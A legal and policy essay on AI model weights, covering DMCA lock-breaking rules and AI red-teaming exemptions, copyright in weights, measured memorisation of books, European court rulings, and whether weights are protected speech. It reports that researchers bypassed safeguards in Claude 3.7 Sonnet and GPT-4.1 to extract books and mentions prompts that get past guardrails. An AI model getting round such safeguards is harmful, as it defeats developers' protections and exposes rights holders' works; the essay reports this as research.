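### The ban on breaking locks

In 1998 Congress gave copyright owners a further power through Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technical measure, such as encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. A person can break this rule without infringing any copyright. Courts can award between $200 and $2,500 in damages for each act, and the DMCA separately bans supplying tools for bypassing these measures.

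This affects people who test software for safety, because they may have to break a lock to look inside. The statute allows security testing only with permission from the computer's owner or operator. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Librarian approved a general exemption for good-faith security research in 2015 and widened it in 2018. This exemption covers research on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on someone else's system with the owner's or operator's permission.

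Suppose the spam filter comes locked inside a phone. A researcher who breaks the lock to see whether criminals can get past the filter is probably within the exemption. She is less clearly covered if she wants to know why the filter discards hospital messages, which is a fault but not a security flaw. Section 1201 applies only if the lock protects a copyrighted work, so the answer could also depend on whether it protects the filter's code or only its weights. If weights fall outside copyright, she can break a lock that protects only the weights without violating section 1201.

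In the 2024 cycle, supporters of AI testing tried to get research into other faults exempted, as security research already was. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a petition from Jonathan Weiss to allow bypassing access controls on generative AI models in order to study bias. Security companies and academics widened the proposal to "trustworthiness" research, which would include research on discrimination and synthetic sexual imagery. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Film, music and app industry groups opposed the exemption and argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the terms of service.

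The Register agreed with the opponents on that point. She found that the research was probably not infringing and was socially important. But the researchers had complained about account requirements, query limits, and filters on model output. In her view, these problems came from companies' control over their own hosted services, and an exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing an account. The proposed wording would not have helped either, since it covered hosted systems only where the owner or operator had authorised the work, and a researcher with authorisation needs no exemption.

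The Register of Copyrights did not decide whether copyright covers generative AI models. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that nobody had conclusively determined this, and that users of a hosted service might never reach the model itself, only a program that passes messages to and from it. The Librarian of Congress followed the Register's advice, and the Office's final rule took effect on 28 October 2024.

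The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's reasoning, which it interpreted as clarifying that common techniques, such as writing prompts that get past a model's guardrails, do not by themselves violate section 1201. That offers some reassurance to researchers who fear a DMCA lawsuit, but it does not help those whose accounts the developer closes. Several of the academics who supported the petition said that the risk of losing an account was enough to deter researchers.

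The same record describes a better remedy, though not a legal one, which is to release model weights. Independent researchers had concentrated on Meta's open-weight models because they could download and test them on their own machines, where no company could cut off their access. The supporters offered no example of section 1201 obstructing that work. They also offered no evidence about models locked inside phones or other devices, where the ban is most likely to have an effect, so the Register had little reason to consider such models.

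She invited researchers to return in the next cycle if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work. That cycle began in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on 28 October that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which drew serious opposition. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the security research exemption, so it should continue until October 2030.

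The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with medical device repair, into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The 2024 refusal stands in the meantime, and any new exemption would take effect in October 2027.

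## Are weights a work of authorship, or a copy of other people's works?

The Register of Copyrights refused the exemption for AI researchers in 2024 without deciding whether copyright covers AI models at all. That question matters to companies that publish weights, because they often attach safety terms to the licence, and a copyright licence has little force unless the company owns a copyright. It also matters to authors and musicians, who want to know whether weights trained on their work contain a copy of it.

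### Can a developer own the copyright?

American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image with his AI system named as its author. The Copyright Office refused in 2022, a federal court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), and an appeals court agreed in 2025. Thaler had said the machine made the image by itself, so the courts did not have to decide how much human involvement would be enough. A developer who has spent months selecting training data has a better case for copyright in the resulting weights than Thaler had for the image.

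Under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, authorship depends on whether a person had "creative control" of the work and "actually formed" its expressive parts. The guidance likens someone who writes a prompt to a client who describes a picture to an artist and leaves the artist to decide how to paint it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley suggest that the same comparison fits training. Developers can steer a model, for example by training it on text with a particular political outlook, but the training procedure sets each weight. In the spam filter, a programmer chose the two emails and the step size, but nobody chose 0.038 as the new value of w₁.

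Photography offers developers a better comparison. In 1884, the Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light, even though a camera formed the image. A developer could argue that it chose the data, the architecture and the training settings. The comparison is weaker on foresight, because Sarony knew roughly how the photograph would look, whereas no developer can picture the weights in advance or make much sense of them afterwards. A developer can predict roughly how the model will behave, but copyright would protect the weights, not the behaviour.

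Weights also have a purely practical function, and copyright does not cover methods of operation. In the Apple case, Judge Sloviter answered this objection by reasoning that a rival could write a different program to do the same thing. Developers could make the same argument, since two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights of similar ability. But the differences between those weights come from chance, so a court would not find an author's choices in them. The Wolters Kluwer post describes function as the hardest obstacle in European law too, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that expression dictated by its technical function is not original.

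Weights compiled from a program with a tool like Tracr are much closer to object code than trained weights are, and the programmer would probably own the copyright in them.

Britain has a rule that seems to suit developers better. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. A company that organised and paid for a training run fits that description well. But the work must still be original, and courts now look for originality in an author's own intellectual creation, a test that fits poorly with a work that has no human author. Courts have hardly ever applied the rule, and it may not last. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to abolish it, and in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI it proposed doing so.

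### The European database right

The EU's database right lets the maker of a database control the extraction and reuse of substantial parts of it for 15 years. Two of the right's requirements are obstacles to the Wolters Kluwer post's argument that weights qualify.

The first is that a database must be a collection of independent items. In a 2004 case about football fixture lists, the Court of Justice held that items are independent if they can be separated without affecting their value as information. The spam filter's weights seem to fail this test, because the number 1 is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know that it multiplies the count of links. The post relies on a later ruling, in which the court let a topographical map qualify and assessed the value of the items to anyone interested in them, not just to a typical user.

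Under the second requirement, only the maker's investment in collecting existing material counts, not investment in creating new material. Training appears to create weights, but the post argues that they represent information that already existed in the training data, or alternatively that they are only numbers, which existed beforehand. The second argument is too broad, since every number exists beforehand. The first is more plausible, but a developer who relies on it comes close to saying that the weights store other people's work.

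If a court did accept the argument, the right would help enforce safety terms, because it binds people who never agreed to a licence. It would also cover modified versions that keep a substantial part of the original weights. But it protects only makers based in the EU, so it would not protect Meta or China's Alibaba.

### What becomes of the safety terms

Meta's policy for its open-weight model Llama 2 forbids using the model to promote violence or terrorism, or to practise medicine without a licence. Suppose someone downloads the model from Meta, accepts the terms and posts the weights on another site, where a fraudster downloads them. If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, it could sue the fraudster for copying them without permission. If not, it has to rely on a contract the fraudster never accepted.

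Copyright in the weights would not let a developer enforce every license term through copyright law. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are ordinary promises, and enforce only conditions through copyright. A ban on writing phishing emails could easily be a covenant. The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law can override state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley think recent decisions have made that more likely.

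They knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even for clear misuse. Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. A company that hosts its own model can at least close accounts, as OpenAI did when a developer used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

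This matters because governments have taken licence terms seriously as a safety measure. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open-weight models, Meta pointed to its policy against high-risk uses, and California's AI Transparency Act requires certain terms in model licences. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that ban the harmful uses directly. They also see some benefit in licence terms being unenforceable, because companies have used such terms against researchers who test their models. Midjourney, an image-generation company, warned users that if their infringement cost it money, it would collect that money from them. Researchers were then testing whether models could produce infringing images, and the company dropped the warning after they complained.

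A company could also claim ownership of a model's weights by training the model to memorise text the company owns, then arguing that the weights are a compressed copy of that text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company will try this, because authors are already making the same argument about companies' use of their books.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that Meta and others used to train models. The team picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

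The method takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50, and calculates the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = P(token 51) × P(token 52) × … × P(token 100)

where each factor is the chance of the correct token given everything before it. These products shrink quickly. A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance has only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right, because 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. The team counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, which means the model would produce it about once in 1,000 attempts. They then moved forward ten characters and repeated the test until the end of the book. For *The Great Gatsby*, that came to about 27,000 passages.

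Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest extractable share for more of the 200 books than any other model, but on average it could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. The extractable share varied widely between books, however. The table gives the share of two books that Cooper and colleagues could extract at different levels of probability.

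| Model | Book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
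| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Richard Kadrey was one of the authors suing Meta. His book *Sandman Slim* was in the training data, but Llama had memorised almost none of it. Popularity partly explains this, since text that appears on many websites is more likely to be memorised, but a developer's choices matter too. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for a DeepSeek model and 5.8% for a Qwen model of similar size. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones.

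To check whether a good language model could guess the next 50 tokens without having memorised them, the team ran the test on Llama with books published after its training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came anywhere near the threshold. In one novel, Llama's chance of producing the likeliest of about 62,000 passages was roughly one in 10 quadrillion.

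The figures probably understate memorisation. When the team gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* instead of 50, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. For *Harry Potter*, they started the model with the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a search method that looks for the most probable continuation. Apart from some help at the chapter breaks, the model produced the rest of the 304-page book from its own output, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1.

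These were open-weight models that continue text, without a chatbot's training or filters. Hosted chatbots are harder to test, but they memorise too. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* describes a 2026 study in which researchers extracted long stretches of books from four commercial models. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

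### Munich and London disagree

The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I) was the first court to hold that a language model contains copies of other people's works. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, and it returned altered versions. For some requests, the lawyers used custom chatbots with web search switched off, so the answers had to come from the model.

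LG München I largely ruled for GEMA in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Simple prompts produced the lyrics, which satisfied the court that the models had memorised them. It held that a work is physically present in a model even if training has broken it up into parameters and nobody can identify which ones hold it. German law lets developers copy works to assemble data for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception does not cover copying during training itself. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, since a user who simply asks for lyrics has not provoked the infringement. OpenAI appealed, and according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), the appeal was still pending in August 2026.

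In July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. GEMA's staff had typed in the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs, and Suno's outputs resembled the originals. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in Germany, where servers close to users held a copy of the model. It also banned Suno from offering the songs to the German public through the service and from training on them in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes this as the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can create liability under German copyright law.

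A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, said that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training, for lack of evidence that any had taken place in Britain, and its copyright claim over the outputs. Its remaining copyright argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights do not store the pictures. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal.

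The two courts disagree about the principle, but they also had different evidence. GEMA could show lyrics that the model reproduced word for word. Getty's remaining case did not depend on Stable Diffusion reproducing any particular photograph, so the London court did not have to decide what would follow if the model had memorised one. A British court faced with Llama's memorisation of *Harry Potter* might well find it harder to say that the weights store no copies.

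No American court had decided the question by mid-2026. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is an adaptation of everything in its training data, and one called it "nonsensical". The Copyright Office reasoned in 2025 that weights are a fixed, physical record, so whatever they contain is a fixed copy too.

### A test based on how easily the text comes out

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley and Feder Cooper, who also worked on the book experiments, complain that the Copyright Office cited no case for this. They predict that American courts will ask how easily someone can get the work out of the model. On that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The prediction does not especially favour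 those companies.

The hard cases are in between, where a model produces a passage once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that such a model doesn't contain a copy. Microsoft Word can produce any book ever written if someone types the right keys, but nobody would say that Word contains them all. A model that rarely produces a passage holds what they call "a set of ingredients", and the copy is made only when the model outputs the passage.

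The comparison with Word is limited, because Word does not make *Harry Potter* any more likely than gibberish. Lemley and Cooper also acknowledge that a passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be the most likely continuation, in which case a search for the most probable text finds it on the first attempt. So the same weights might be judged to contain a copy by one method but not by another. They might even become an infringing copy years after release, without any change to the file, because somebody has published a better way to search it.

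Even if a court found that the weights contained a copy, it could still treat the copying as fair use or as too trivial to matter. If neither defence worked, open-weight developers would be in the worst position, because every download would make another copy. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded one million times, which would mean a million copies of *Harry Potter*. A company that keeps the same weights on its own servers makes far fewer copies. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for treating the two differently, and doing so would penalise the developers whose models outsiders can examine most freely.

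### What copyright suits do to the evidence

Outside experts examine models in copyright suits, but they look for copied text. GEMA won without seeing OpenAI's weights, because the model's answers to ordinary questions were enough evidence. The court ordered OpenAI to account for the extent of the copying and the revenue it earned, which would be of almost no use to a safety investigator. The experts' methods would be more useful. For example, the probability test that finds a novel in the weights would also find a person's medical records, if the examiner already had the records to test with.

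Accident investigators need a model as it was on the day of the accident, and copyright remedies could destroy or alter it. American law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. OpenAI could not just delete the articles from the weights instead, because nobody knows how to remove memorised text completely, and attempts can change the model's behaviour in other ways.

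GPT-4o, one of the two models in the Munich case, is also the subject of the wrongful-death lawsuits in the United States. If a court ordered OpenAI to destroy every copy, the families would lose the chance to have an expert test it. The Munich order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but does not require it to destroy every copy. According to Hogan Lovells, the order covers storage on infrastructure in Germany. The court's reasoning still complicates keeping old weights as evidence, because the archived copy would also contain the lyrics.

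American judges can avoid this because the statute lets them order "destruction or other reasonable disposition". A judge could, for example, have the company give a sealed copy to a neutral custodian and delete the rest. Lemley and Cooper also see good fairness reasons not to destroy models. But a judge in a copyright case may not know that plaintiffs in another court need the file, so the families' lawyers would have to tell the judge.

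Auditors could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If weights contain a copy of a novel, an auditor who downloads them copies the novel too, and would need to rely on fair use or some other exception. Remote access avoids this, because the auditor can run tests without taking a copy.

Copyright also gives developers a reason not to check what their models have memorised. Under a test based on ease of extraction, a company that invents a better extraction method produces evidence against itself. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with a normal maximum of $30,000, and an internal report listing the books a model has memorised would help prove that the company knew. GEMA made a similar argument against Suno, saying it must have known about memorisation by 2021, when a well-known study of the problem appeared.

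Not knowing what a model has memorised is a poor defence, since infringement does not require knowledge. It works better for companies that host their models, because they can limit what outsiders see, whereas anyone can test an open-weight model. Developers also have reasons to test for memorisation. A developer that wants to argue that its filters make extraction impractical has to test them, and removing duplicates from the training data, which reduces memorisation, works best if someone measures the result. Cooper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who decide to shield models from copyright claims might withhold the shield from developers whose training choices were known to increase memorisation. That condition would give companies a reason to keep records of their tests, which an investigator could later ask for.

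## When is code speech, and are weights speech?

A developer that owns no copyright in its weights can still publish them. In the United States it may have a constitutional right to do so, because the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and covers publishing other people's words, as newspapers do when they print readers' letters.

Judges take a free speech claim in two steps. They first decide whether the First Amendment covers the activity, as it covers handing out a pamphlet but not robbing a bank. If it does, they ask how good a reason the government needs. A law aimed at what people say must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A law that restricts speech only as a side effect faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit. A prior restraint, meaning a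 ban or licence requirement that stops speech before publication, is even harder to defend, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. If the First Amendment does not cover the activity, the government needs little more than a plausible reason.

### Encryption and DVDs

In the 1990s, American export rules listed encryption software alongside munitions. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it, and Bernstein sued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers write source code for one another to read, much as mathematicians write equations, and the evidence showed that they used it to test hypotheses and review each other's work.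 The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, and it lacked the safeguards such a restraint needs. The trial judge had also treated object code as speech, but the appeals court expressed no opinion on that because it had no evidence of anyone using object code to express anything.

The *Bernstein* ruling has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then settled and let Bernstein post his code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) observes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that other courts have still cited the opinion widely.

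Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Unlike the Ninth Circuit, they did not ask for evidence of expressive use. They said that what the code could do mattered only in deciding whether the export rules on encryption survived intermediate scrutiny, and they sent that question back to the lower court.

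In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Corley under the DMCA's ban on supplying tools that bypass copy protection, because he had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit said that code addressed to a computer is never speech, and code addressed to an ordinary user may or may not be. Code that one programmer sends to another is speech, whether it is source or object code, since a skilled person can make some sense of both. The court compared this to a novel written in ones and zeros, which would still be a novel. Although the court treated Corley's code as speech, it applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled against him, because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs and not any information the code might convey to a reader.

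### The printed-gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped offering the files to the state's residents. That November, the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose members wanted the files, argued that all computer code is speech.

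A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case because the complaint listed many types of file but explained too little about what any of them expressed. The judge invited the plaintiffs to add detail, and they declined. A unanimous panel of the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026.

Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts may not assume it does, because all code performs a function. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use the law restricts communicates ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, falls outside the First Amendment, so a ban on it does not have to pass even intermediate scrutiny.

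Krause rejected the comparison with musical scores. She reasoned that writing and playing music are always expressive, whereas code can make a machine carry out a task that expresses nothing. In her view, code isn't speech just because people could learn something from it. She cited the law professor Orin Kerr's point that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to rob a bank. Code reminded her more of aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as tools, like a compass.

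She gave judges five factors to consider: the technical nature of the code, how people use it in context, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates. The panel did not apply these factors to the gun files because the complaint contained too little information.

| Case | Source code | Object code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999, withdrawn) | Speech, on evidence of how cryptographers used it | No opinion | Prior restraint; the licence scheme failed |
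| *Junger* (2000) | Speech | Not at issue | Intermediate scrutiny, left to the trial court |
| *Corley* (2001) | Speech between programmers | Speech between programmers | Intermediate scrutiny; the ban survived |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Depends on its use | Depends on its use | Five factors; the court did not reach scrutiny |

Krause also remarked that the First Amendment gives manufacturers no "absolute protection against tort liability" when defective code in their products causes damage. The remark does not bind later courts, because nobody in the case was suing over an injury, and the word "absolute" leaves room for partial protection. It would still help the patient who missed the hospital appointment, because the developer of the spam filter would struggle to end that lawsuit just by pointing out that code can be speech.

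Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as also improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, provided that judges find their code expressive enough.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case, No. 26-184, on 10 August 2026. Their first question, a procedural one, is whether New Jersey's federal court should have sent the case back to Texas. The second is whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates "without more".

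Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function at the wrong step. Courts first treat threats and incitement as speech, then ask when the government may punish them. The company wants courts to analyze code in the same order. The order affects the outcome of cases because a weak claim gets a hearing under *Junger*, even if it then loses, while the Third Circuit's rule denies a hearing to plaintiffs who don't explain the technology in detail before the exchange of evidence begins. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted its five factors and refused temporary relief in another dispute over code.

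The justices have a reason to decline to hear this case. Krause's first ground for dismissal was that the complaint did not identify which files the New Jersey law restricted, and the complaint might have failed under *Junger* for the same reason.

In September, New Jersey waived its right to respond in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), according to the Supreme Court's docket. The Court asked for a response anyway, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court has not yet announced whether it will hear the case. If it declines, the Third Circuit's test will bind federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Most of the large American AI developers are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, where the withdrawal of *Bernstein* left the question open.

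### The five factors applied to weights

**Technical nature.** Trained weights resemble object code more than source code. Krause acknowledged that the gun files did not fit neatly into either category, so a judge would not have to classify weights as one or the other. Someone who published weights compiled with Tracr could at least show that the numbers express a design that a person wrote.

Most people who download weights just run the model, but researchers also study them and repeat each other's experiments. Bernstein won with evidence of this sort, and a university laboratory that published weights with a paper so that others could check its results might win the same way. A company that released weights for customers to build into products would find it harder to win.

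A developer that loads weights onto its own servers is communicating with a machine. Open release does reach people, but most of them simply run the file on a computer. For example, when an email provider installs a spam filter, the filter's developer has not communicated anything to anyone.

Purpose provides the strongest argument for treating a language model's weights as speech. A chatbot's function is itself expressive because it produces text for people to read, whereas a spam filter sorts mail. The argument is weaker when the same model works as an agent that moves money or runs commands on a server.

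To show that its model's weights convey a message, a developer could argue that they encode text the model has memorised, as Llama's do with *Harry Potter*. But that would admit the copying that authors complain of, and the expression would be J.K. Rowling's. The developer would do better to argue that the weights express its own choices about how the model should answer, such as the political outlook it trained into the model. It would need evidence of those choices, so it would have to disclose its training records to get the protection.

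Commercial weights would probably fail this test unless judges counted the model's output as something the weights communicate, and commentators disagree about whether it should count.

### Instructions or expression?

In March 2024, Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and other organisations and academics sent a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), to the US Commerce Department, which was consulting on open-weight models. The letter warned that broad export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", citing *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson both signed it, although they doubt that weights have a human author. These positions are compatible because the letter concerned the freedom to publish weights, not the ownership of them.

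In its own longer comments, CDT (2024) conceded that weights are not code and that people cannot read them. It accepted that this might matter, because the earlier courts had considered it relevant that some programmers could read source code. But it argued that people read weights with the help of software. Someone who runs the model receives text and images derived from the weights, and the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information as well as to give it. On that view, weights are more expressive than encryption code, which only scrambles messages. CDT overstated one precedent. It described *Junger* as finding that the government had failed to justify its export rules, but the Sixth Circuit left that question to the trial court.

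Rozenshtein answered the joint letter ten days later. He put the Python code for a toy model next to a list of its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can learn nothing from the list without running the model or analysing it by computer. Code is speech, he argued, only when its expressive function outweighs its practical one, and weights mainly make a machine perform calculations. In one place he writes that this is all they do, which is too strong given how much researchers learn from them, but his argument requires only that it be their main function. He also thinks that courts have avoided treating object code as speech, which is hard to reconcile with *Corley*.

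Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar result. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write in Python and discuss with each other, but not the weights, which nobody discusses number by number. They rely on the claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the court left that question undecided. Both want the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, which their conclusion would make easier. Still, they advise lawmakers to plan for a high level of First Amendment protection.

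Each side also argues by analogy:

- **Scientific data.** A seismograph's raw output is as opaque as a list of weights, but a ban on publishing it would alarm most judges. Rozenshtein's reply is that people use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. The Supreme Court did write in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and spreading information is speech. As Krause pointed out, though, it decided that case on another ground, namely that the law singled out messages the state disliked. The comparison fits best when a researcher publishes weights for others to study.
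- **Musical scores.** Musicians can read a score, and nobody can read a large model's weights. The piano roll from the 1908 copyright case is a closer match, since a machine turned it into music. A ban on piano rolls of protest songs would obviously restrict music, which helps CDT. The difference is that a roll plays a tune somebody chose, whereas a model writes whatever its user asks for.
- **Video games.** The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the First Amendment protects video games. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a game, even if he is right that its object code is not speech. He accepts too that a limit on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them using a model, but adds that most people use hosted models and never need the weights. That is no answer for a lawyer who may not send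 clients' files to another company, or a researcher whose account the developer has closed.

The video game comparison seems the most useful of the three because it shifts the question from whether anyone can read the file to what people lose when they cannot have it.

### Speech in the weights and speech in the outputs

*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates three possible holders of free speech rights in a chatbot's output: the AI system, its users and its developer. Mark and Scher doubt that a court would give rights to the system. Corporations have free speech rights because they are made up of people, and a model is not. Users have a much stronger claim. Somebody who writes a campaign leaflet with a model's help is still speaking, even if the wording surprises her. Readers have rights too, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda.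 Chatbot companies have used these arguments to defend themselves against injury suits.

Protection for a model's outputs does not automatically extend to its weights. The weights do not contain any particular leaflet the model might write, and the government could restrict who may copy the file without restricting any of the outputs.

Speech and conduct are harder to separate once the government gives its reason for the restriction. A printable gun file is dangerous because people can use it to make a gun. A language model might be dangerous because it can break into a computer network, which is conduct, or because it can tell people how to make a pathogen. If a state restricts weights for the second reason, it is regulating them because of the content of the speech they produce. Mark and Scher think courts could well treat safety tests of a model's text as rules about content, which would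 trigger strict scrutiny.

Mark and Scher believe a rule about biological weapons could survive even that. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was planning an imminent attack. They expect judges to be less receptive to the more abstract fear that a model might escape human control.

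### A licence before release

Suppose Congress forbade the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until an agency was satisfied it was safe. CDT agrees with Mark and Scher that this would be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

An outright ban on publishing is the hardest kind of speech restriction to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban. Mark and Scher describe the standard as proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

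Licensing schemes have a better chance if they include safeguards that courts developed partly in film censorship cases. The agency needs clear standards and must decide promptly. The applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. The imaginary statute fails on every count, because "satisfied that it is safe" is not a standard and the agency could take years to decide. A version that named the tests, gave the agency 60 days and required it to prove the danger to a judge would be much stronger. If a court decided that the rule did not depend on content, Mark and Scher think it would not need these safeguards.

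CDT would still object to the threshold. In March 2024 it argued that training operations are a poor measure of danger and that a rule based on them restricts harmless models along with harmful ones. It also argued that nobody had yet shown that open-weight models added much risk beyond what closed models and the internet already allowed. But a judge today would look at evidence about far more capable models.

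Because nobody can recall published weights, the government would probably have an advantage while a lawsuit was under way. In Defense Distributed's earlier case against federal export rules, the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to let the company post its files before the case was over. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the majority reasoned that posting them could permanently harm national security, whereas delay would harm the company's rights only temporarily. The dissent objected that the government could then suppress lawful, unclassified information just by invoking national security. The government settled in 2018, and a State Department spokesman later confirmed that the Justice Department had expected to lose. A developer that challenged a release licence might therefore spend years unable to publish, even if it eventually won.

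Export law already has an exception for published software, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog traces to First Amendment values.

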